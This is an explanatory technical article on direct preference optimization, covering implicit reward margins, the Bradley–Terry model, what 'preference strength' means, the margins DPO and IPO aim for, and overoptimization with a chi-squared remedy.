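# Should implicit reward margins track the strength of human preference?

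## What is an implicit reward margin, and what does it mean for a preference to be strong?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had until then used to train models on such judgments. In the paper's tests, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did about as well as RLHF or better. Many variants followed, and Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) catalogue a good number of them in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*.

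DPO trains a model to give the better response more probability, relative to the worse one, than the starting model did. The implicit reward margin is the size of that increase, in the units that DPO uses for reward.

A person may find one answer barely better than another, or far better, but the usual training data record only which answer the person preferred. Whether a stronger preference should go with a larger margin is a harder question than it looks, partly because people mean at least three things when they call a preference strong.

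### Preference pairs and the reference model

The data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two model-written responses and a label for the one a person preferred.

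Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative next to it, and that both may be wrong. Lambert also describes the forms that annotators fill in, which often ask how much better one answer is than the other. A common form has a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used eight points and allowed no tie. The developers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training, which discarded the information about how strong each preference was.

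DPO also uses a reference model, a frozen model against which it measures all changes in the model being trained. The reference is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). If the user doesn't specify one, Hugging Face's software uses the model as it was just before DPO began.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison yields a winner, and RLHF needs a number. The link between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

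$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks $y_1$.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) explains the formula as a model of noisy judgment. Each reward gets an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the person picks the response with the higher total. The probability of picking $y_1$ is then exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. People sometimes pick the worse response by accident, but they do so less often as the true gap grows, so a statistician can infer the size of the gap from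 how often each response wins. If $y_1$ wins 88% of the time, for example, the gap must be about 2. This inference holds only if the errors have the same spread for every pair.

In classic RLHF a developer trains a separate reward model to make the observed choices probable, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model $\pi$ towards

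$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term favours responses with high reward. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The coefficient beta sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and that without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

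### The derivation of DPO

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model and of the reinforcement learning, and it does so with algebra.

Start by solving the objective exactly. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, so dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

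The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. That product is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses need not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, repairs this and gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The remaining quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

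As a recipe this is of little use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text that the model could write. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels. Everything left is a probability that a language model can compute. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

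$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log ratio of a response, the amount by which training has changed its log-probability.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal model. Each family of such reward functions has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. The proof establishes what the formula can represent, but it does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs, most with a single label, will produce the right rewards.

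### Implicit reward and margin

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The margin of a pair is the difference:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Here $\sigma(m)$ is the predicted preference probability, which is how often people would pick the chosen response if the implicit rewards were their actual rewards.

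Papers differ on whether the margin includes beta. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, include it in the reward difference, as does *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) in its "DPO margin". *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses "preference margin" for the difference in log ratios without beta, and "scaled" margin for the version with it. At a beta of 0.1 the two versions differ by a factor of ten, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. Training software, such as Hugging Face's, logs the version with beta.

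This example uses made-up numbers, with beta set to 0.1. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so values far below zero are normal.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability, trained model | −41 | −49 |
| Log ratio (trained minus reference) | +1 | −9 |
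| Implicit reward (times 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.9 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the predicted preference for the chosen response is 73%. This preference is modest, but training has multiplied the odds of the model writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000. The reference model was about 7 times more likely to write the rejected response, and the trained model is about 3,000 times more likely to write the chosen one.

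Now suppose the reference model had assigned log-probabilities of −55 to the chosen response and −40 to the rejected one, and training produced the same shifts of +1 and −9. The margin is again 1.0, but the trained model's log-probabilities are now −54 and −49, so the rejected response is still almost 150 times likelier than the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes the general point that when the reference model disfavours the chosen response, the trained model can reach a low loss while still favouring the rejected one. The margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and does not by itself determine which of the two responses the model is more likely to write.

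The same margin, and so the same predicted preference, can also represent very different changes in a model, depending on beta. A predicted preference of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, hence a margin of $\log 9 = 2.197$. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default, and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of that company's training service, recommends the same starting value. At 0.1, the difference in log ratios has to be 21.97, so the odds of chosen over rejected must rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, relative to the reference model. The change per token can be small, because the factor accumulates over tokens. If both responses have 100 tokens, it is enough for each token of the chosen response to become about 12% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less. At a beta of 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used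 for summarization, the required factor is only 81.

### Three meanings of a strong preference

On the human side, "preference strength" covers several things, and one can be high while another is low.

The intensity of a preference is how much better one response is than the other for the person judging. Suppose someone asks when the last train home leaves. One response gives the right time, and the other gives a time half an hour too late, which would make the person miss the train. If the second response instead gave the right time below three paragraphs on the history of the line, the person would still prefer the first, but by much less.

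Annotator confidence is how sure one annotator is of which response is better. For example, an annotator with school Spanish might compare two Spanish translations of a tenancy agreement, lean towards one, and put her chance of being right at 60%. One of the translations may have the notice period wrong, which would matter a great deal to the tenant, but she can't tell which. Her confidence is low even though the intensity of the preference would be high for someone who could read both.

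Agreement rate is the share of judgments that favour the same response, measured across annotators or across repetitions. Suppose a hundred people compare two birthday verses for a colleague, one sentimental and one dry, and sixty choose the dry one. The agreement rate is only 60%, but each person may be quite certain of their own preference.

Unanimity doesn't show that a preference is important either. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same gap in reward, even though the spelling error is trivial and the medical advice could injure someone.

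Annotators can also have strong preferences that produce no Bradley–Terry gap. A woman asks whether to move her father, who has dementia and wants to stay at home, into a care home. One response advises the move and the other advises against it. Annotators split evenly, and many on each side think the other advice would do real harm. The even split gives a gap of zero, the same as for two responses that differ only by a comma.

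Amini and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference, not its extent. The probability can measure extent only if the noise has the same spread on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues drop that assumption. If the random error on a given prompt has spread $q$, the probability of a choice becomes $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/q\big)$. A reward gap of 2 with a spread of 1 and a reward gap of 4 with a spread of 2 both produce 88% agreement, so no number of votes can distinguish them. A vague prompt could easily have the larger spread.

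Low agreement also has more than one cause. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that can be measured and is reasonable to train on. But they warn that inconsistent answers can also come from people who have no preference and answer only because the form requires it, or from habits such as reacting to the order of the responses. Annotators may also understand the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their disagreement is about the meaning of the word.

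In practice the three overlap somewhat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first marked one response as "much" better, and in 58.6% of those where they had marked it as "slightly" better. So stronger stated preferences were more likely to be repeated. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few people and comparisons, and about a quarter of the "much" better preferences did not hold for three days.

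The scale that Meta's annotators used for the Llama 2 models, quoted by Amini and colleagues, also blurs the distinction. It runs from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", so the bottom option covers both a tiny difference and a doubtful judgment. The annotator with school Spanish would have to tick it, however much depended on the lease. Agreement rates are expensive to measure because each pair needs several annotations. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically hold a single comparison for each pair, which is too few to compute a rate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives three annotators per item as typical of sparse datasets such as HelpSteer3, and with three votes and no ties the majority's share can only be 67% or 100%. The paper's own dataset has 25 annotations for each of 500 pairs, but even then an observed rate of 75% for a pair has a standard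 error of about nine percentage points.

Researchers who want margins to track the strength of a preference mostly mean its intensity. For instance, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) defines a stronger preference as one with a larger difference in reward. But DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a margin into a probability of choice, and that is closer to an agreement rate than to intensity.

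How a margin would match the strength of a preference depends on whether strength means intensity, the annotator's confidence or the agreement rate. If 75% of annotators decide a pair the same way, the margin that matches their agreement rate under the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.10. One annotator's 75% confidence could be converted the same way, but the margin would then reflect that person's doubt rather than disagreement among annotators. Intensity has no such conversion, so somebody has to decide how many units of reward "much better" is worth. The designers of some losses do this by subtracting an offset from the margin, so that stronger preferences require larger margins. A match can also be loose, with margins only in the same order as the preferences, or strict, with margins proportional to them. The question is then which of the three kinds of strength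 the margin should match, if any.

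## What size of margin does the standard loss aim for?

For a pair that many people have judged, the DPO loss has a definite best margin. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefer response A to response B, and let $m$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. Each vote for A adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss. Each vote for B adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$, because B is then the chosen response and the difference changes sign. The average loss and its slope are

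$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p.$$

The loss falls while the predicted preference $\sigma(m)$ is below the agreement rate and rises once it is above, so the minimum is where the two are equal:

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The standard loss aims for a margin equal to the log-odds of the agreement rate. This is 0.405 at 60% agreement, 2.197 at 90%, 4.595 at 99%, and infinite when everyone agrees. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that, if a predictor can be any function of the prompt and the two responses, the log-odds is the only one that minimizes the loss over the whole population of judgments.

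The formula includes neither beta nor strength of preference. Beta only sets how far the model's probabilities must move to reach the margin. If 60 people prefer A because it is slightly smoother and 40 reject it because they find it offensive, the best margin is still 0.405 in favour of A. So in this ideal case the margin tracks the agreement rate, and strength of preference affects it only by changing how people vote.

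### One label per pair

Most training sets have one label per pair, so the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at 2.197, and 0.010 at 4.595. It keeps falling toward zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the gap in log ratios goes to infinity for every pair in a dataset if no response occurs in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. This happens whatever the value of beta, though a larger beta can slow it. A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is closer to practice than it looks, since models have billions of parameters and datasets have one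 or a few annotations per pair.

Counts from two public datasets support part of this. Khorasani and colleagues examined the training data of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of responses, and in HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 did. Several annotators judged each HelpSteer3 pair, but the training pipeline used only one combined label, so the loss did not account for disagreement among them.

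Collecting a few votes per pair would not fix the problem. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pair with a true agreement rate of 80% for which a small sample happens to be unanimous. Three independent votes all go to the majority's favourite 51% of the time, and the margin that best fits those votes is infinite. A single vote is always unanimous, and one time in five it favours the response that most people like less.

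### How the push fades

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss, which determines each training step. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ in front is one minus the predicted preference. It starts at 0.5, because the model begins as a copy of the reference and every margin is zero. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.10 at 2.197 and 0.01 at 4.595. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −2.197, the weight is 0.90. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

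The weight also explains why the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the votes. If a pair gets nine votes for A and one for B, the log-odds are 2.197. At that margin, each vote for A pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.1 and the vote for B pushes it down with a weight of 0.9, so the pushes cancel. With a single label there is no opposing push, so the upward push shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

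In the simplest case, where each step changes the margin in proportion to the weight, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so adding 2.3 to a large margin takes about ten times as much training. Real optimizers follow this pattern less closely, but the size of a margin under single labels still depends on the learning rate and when the developer stopped training, as well as on what people thought of the responses.

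This causes trouble for methods that read meaning into the raw number. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses margins to find mislabelled pairs, by looking for labels that the model strongly contradicts. Because margins grow as training sharpens the model, a fixed cutoff would flag an ever larger share of the data. The method therefore divides all margins by a measure of their spread before applying the cutoff. That makes a margin meaningful relative to the others in the same run, though not as a log-odds. (Runaway margins can also harm the model's outputs.)

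### When other pairs supply the missing votes

A model that cannot treat every pair separately may still learn something close to the log-odds, even if each pair has only one label. Suppose annotators see a short answer and a long one for each of 1,000 prompts, and choose the short answer 700 times. If the model cannot tell the cases apart, it must give them all the same margin, and the margin that minimizes the loss is $\log(700/300)$, or about 0.85, just as it would be for one pair with 1,000 votes split the same way.

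*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training with the Bradley–Terry loss amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often the data compare them. If the model can represent the true probabilities, the minimum recovers them. Otherwise, it gives the closest fit by that averaged divergence. This result holds in the limit of unlimited data. The amount of data needed in practice depends on the size of the true margins and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another.

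The log-odds reading is therefore most plausible when a model learns general features from many similar pairs and training stops before it memorizes individual labels, because memorization lets the margin grow without bound again. Wills and colleagues prove error bounds for finite samples, but they clip the models' scores to a fixed range, which rules out infinite margins. They also assume that the population is not unanimous about any pair.

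Pooling can mislead even without memorization, because the model learns the average preference rate across the prompts it pools. Suppose half of those 1,000 prompts ask for a unit conversion, where 95% of people prefer the short answer, and half ask for advice, where 45% do. The average is 70%, which gives a shared margin of 0.85, but the correct margins are 2.94 for conversions and −0.20 for advice.

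The implicit reward also limits which margins are possible. A margin is a difference between two rewards, so for three responses to one prompt, the margin of A over B plus that of B over C must equal the margin of A over C. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the log-odds add up to 2.197, and the model has to predict that 90% prefer A to C. If only 80% do, people still rank the responses consistently, but no set of rewards reproduces their choices. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by how far the log-odds around a triangle of comparisons (A to B, B to C and C to A) are from adding up to zero, and show that a larger model does not remove it. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the training pairs almost never form a triangle, so the constraint seldom stops a model from fitting its labels. It matters for pairs that nobody compared, because their margins are determined only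 by adding other margins.

Ordering a pair of responses correctly is easier than getting the size of the margin right. Doubling every correct margin would leave each pair in the same order but raise a predicted preference of 90% to nearly 99%.

### A fixed target instead of a runaway one

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, object to the log-odds as a training target. They start from a general objective,

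$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big],$$

where $y$ comes from the model in training, $y'$ from a fixed comparison model, and $\tau$ does the job of beta. $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

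One complaint is that the log-odds function gives too much weight to small changes in agreement near 100%. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.405 to the log-odds, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, almost six times as much, even though the first change involves ten people in a hundred and the second fewer than one. Whether this is a fault depends on what the reward represents. Under the Bradley–Terry noise model, a response that wins 99.9% of the time is much better than one that wins 99%.

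Their other complaint, that the log-odds have no upper limit, is harder to answer. If one response always wins, its reward advantage is infinite, and the KL penalty fails to stop the best model from giving the loser zero probability, however large $\tau$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularize the separate reward model, which in practice underfits the data and keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

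Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(p) = p$. The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, without any coefficient. The square penalizes a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow.

For a pair judged many times, a vote for the other response reverses the sign of $h$, so the average loss is

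$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad h^* = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}.$$

This target is linear in the agreement rate and never exceeds $1/(2\tau)$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the same target for a pair whose label is a probability, but its gap includes beta, so the two formulas are not interchangeable. Multiplying $h^*$ by $\tau$ gives a margin in reward units, which can be compared directly with DPO.

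| Agreement rate | DPO: best margin | IPO: best margin | DPO: log-ratio gap at beta 0.1 | IPO: log-ratio gap at tau 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.10 | 4.05 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.099 | 0.25 | 10.99 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.40 | 21.97 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0.49 | 45.95 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | infinite | 5.0 |

Suppose everyone prefers one of two responses, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. Because IPO limits the margin, its best model writes the preferred response 62% of the time when $\tau$ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1. DPO's best model writes it every time at any setting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained tiny models with three possible responses on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on A at every penalty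 strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. These runs confirm the algebra, but they don't show how a language model would behave, because a model with three parameters has nothing to generalize from.

When each pair has one label, IPO gives every pair the same target margin, $1/(2\tau)$, whether 55% or 99% of people would have agreed with the label, so it does not make margins track preference strength. Differences between pairs can come only from pooling, as in DPO, or from how well the model fits each pair. When a prompt has more than two responses, the exact solution depends on how often each response beats the alternatives on average, which may not match the agreement rate for any single pair.

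### Reward and noise in the same number

Suppose that the agreement rates were known exactly. They would still not reveal how much better one response is than another. In the varying-noise model of Khorasani and colleagues, described earlier, multiplying the rewards and the spread $q(x)$ on a prompt by any positive number $c$ leaves every choice probability unchanged:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c\,r(x,y_1)-c\,r(x,y_2)}{c\,q(x)}\right).$$

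DPO sets the spread to 1 on every prompt, so its best margin is the reward difference divided by the true spread. This can reverse the order of two reward differences. Suppose the difference is 1 on an arithmetic question, and the spread is only 0.5 because people can check the answer. On a request for a poem, both are 3. People agree 88% of the time on the arithmetic and 73% on the poems. The best DPO margin is 2 for the arithmetic and 1 for the poems, although the reward difference is three times as large for the poems. IPO's targets, 0.38 and 0.23, are in the same wrong order because they too depend only on the agreement rate.

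If all comparisons within a prompt share one spread, their margins are proportional to the differences in reward. Comparing margins across prompts requires outside information about the size of each prompt's spread.

Khorasani and colleagues work out when known offsets, in fixed reward units, would determine the spread, $q$. Suppose the same pair appears twice, with offsets of 1 and 3, and the model's scores are the margin minus the offset, divided by $q$. The scores differ by $2/q$, which determines $q$. One comparison of two different responses can never do this, and several can do it only if it is impossible to give each response a single number so that the differences between those numbers match all the offsets. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, no prompt in HelpSteer2 met this condition, and 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did. Even for those 12, the theorem requires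 known scores, whereas annotators supply only labels, and a label of "much better" may mean a large difference in reward or an ordinary one that was easy to see.

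## What happens when the gap is pushed too far?

When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss can keep falling for as long as training continues. In experiments, however, the quality of the model's responses typically rises and then declines. This decline is called overoptimization, which happens when further training on a proxy objective makes true quality worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in classic RLHF. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and optimized against the proxy. Past a certain point, more optimization lowered the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would have the same problem.

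### An early peak

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, whose loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, is zero once the margin $m$ reaches 1. They ran each method at seven values of beta for one pass through the data. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

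As KL divergence from the reference model increased, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). When beta was small enough to let a model move far from the reference, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, and further training made the summaries worse. The smallest model moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which has a bounded target, but declined under DPO and SLiC.

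To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a curve from the earlier work on reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]}.$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for a hump than for this formula. A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip in a single run is not evidence of a decline. But the hump appeared across losses and model sizes, and also when the team trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

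The usual training statistics do little to predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in KL divergence from the reference model. This can happen because, depending on beta, very different changes in the model can produce the same margin and therefore the same loss.

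*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for AI agents that handle customer requests. One configuration's score on banking tasks collapsed to 0.01. The implicit reward margin could be large even when the probability of correct responses had fallen. For picking a checkpoint, the margin was less useful than whether the chosen responses had a positive implicit reward.

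### Few pairs, many possible responses

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token responses, but the 92,000 pairs of summaries contain at most 184,000 responses. For each pair, the loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. If both responses become less likely by the same factor, this difference stays the same, and the probability they lose can go to responses that nobody has judged.

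Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is lowest when the model gives A and B equal probability, assuming the reference model did so too. This is true of a model that writes A and B half the time each, but also of one that almost always writes C and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B. Both models have the same loss, even though C may be nonsense.

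They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using three example paths and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. When they repeated the DPO run, the probabilities differed, as one would expect if many solutions fit the same pair equally well.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result: a training step does not change the probability of a good response that could never appear in the comparisons. This can hold exactly only if training on some responses does not affect any others. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so the probabilities of unjudged responses do change, but the loss has no term that favors the good ones over the bad ones.

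Missing data may not be the whole explanation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, cite experiments in which methods that sample new responses during training also overoptimized, but less than methods that use a fixed dataset. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference. Their own explanation concerns the penalty that is supposed to keep the model near the reference. Near a margin of zero, the DPO loss is approximately

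$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the margin up, and the squared term holds it back. If the responses come from the model being trained, the squared term pulls on average in the same direction as a KL penalty. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from an earlier model. As the trained model drifts away from it, the squared term keeps restraining the earlier model's responses rather than the ones the trained model now writes. In a problem with four responses, the squared term's pull soon diverged from that of a true KL penalty as beta fell, and at some settings the two pulled in opposite directions.

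Nguyen and colleagues therefore give more weight to pairs whose responses the current model is likely to write, and cap the weights to keep training stable. This reduced overoptimization, especially when beta was small.

### The chi-squared penalty

A different remedy changes the penalty itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from acting on errors in its implicit reward. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster as a response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), needs only a small change to DPO. If $z$ is the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, and χPO's is

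$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

The loss is otherwise the same, except that χPO also clips the margin to a fixed range.

The extra $z$ matters when a response gains probability. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1 and a rejected response that keeps its original probability, the chosen response must become about 22,000 times more likely under DPO, but only about 9 times more likely under χPO. The extra $z$ has little effect on how far the rejected response's probability must fall, because $z$ is then close to zero and the logarithm dominates.

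Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses and two candidate reward functions. Both functions give A a reward of 0.5 and D a reward of 0. One gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the other reverses them. The reference model seldom writes B or C, so a small dataset may contain neither, and then training cannot tell which function is right. Suppose B is really the good response and training settles on C. With ten comparisons and a beta of 0.1, the formulas give these probabilities:

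| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward. DPO almost always writes C, which nobody has judged, and ends up far worse than the reference model. χPO mostly writes A, which the data cover, and ends up slightly better than the reference.

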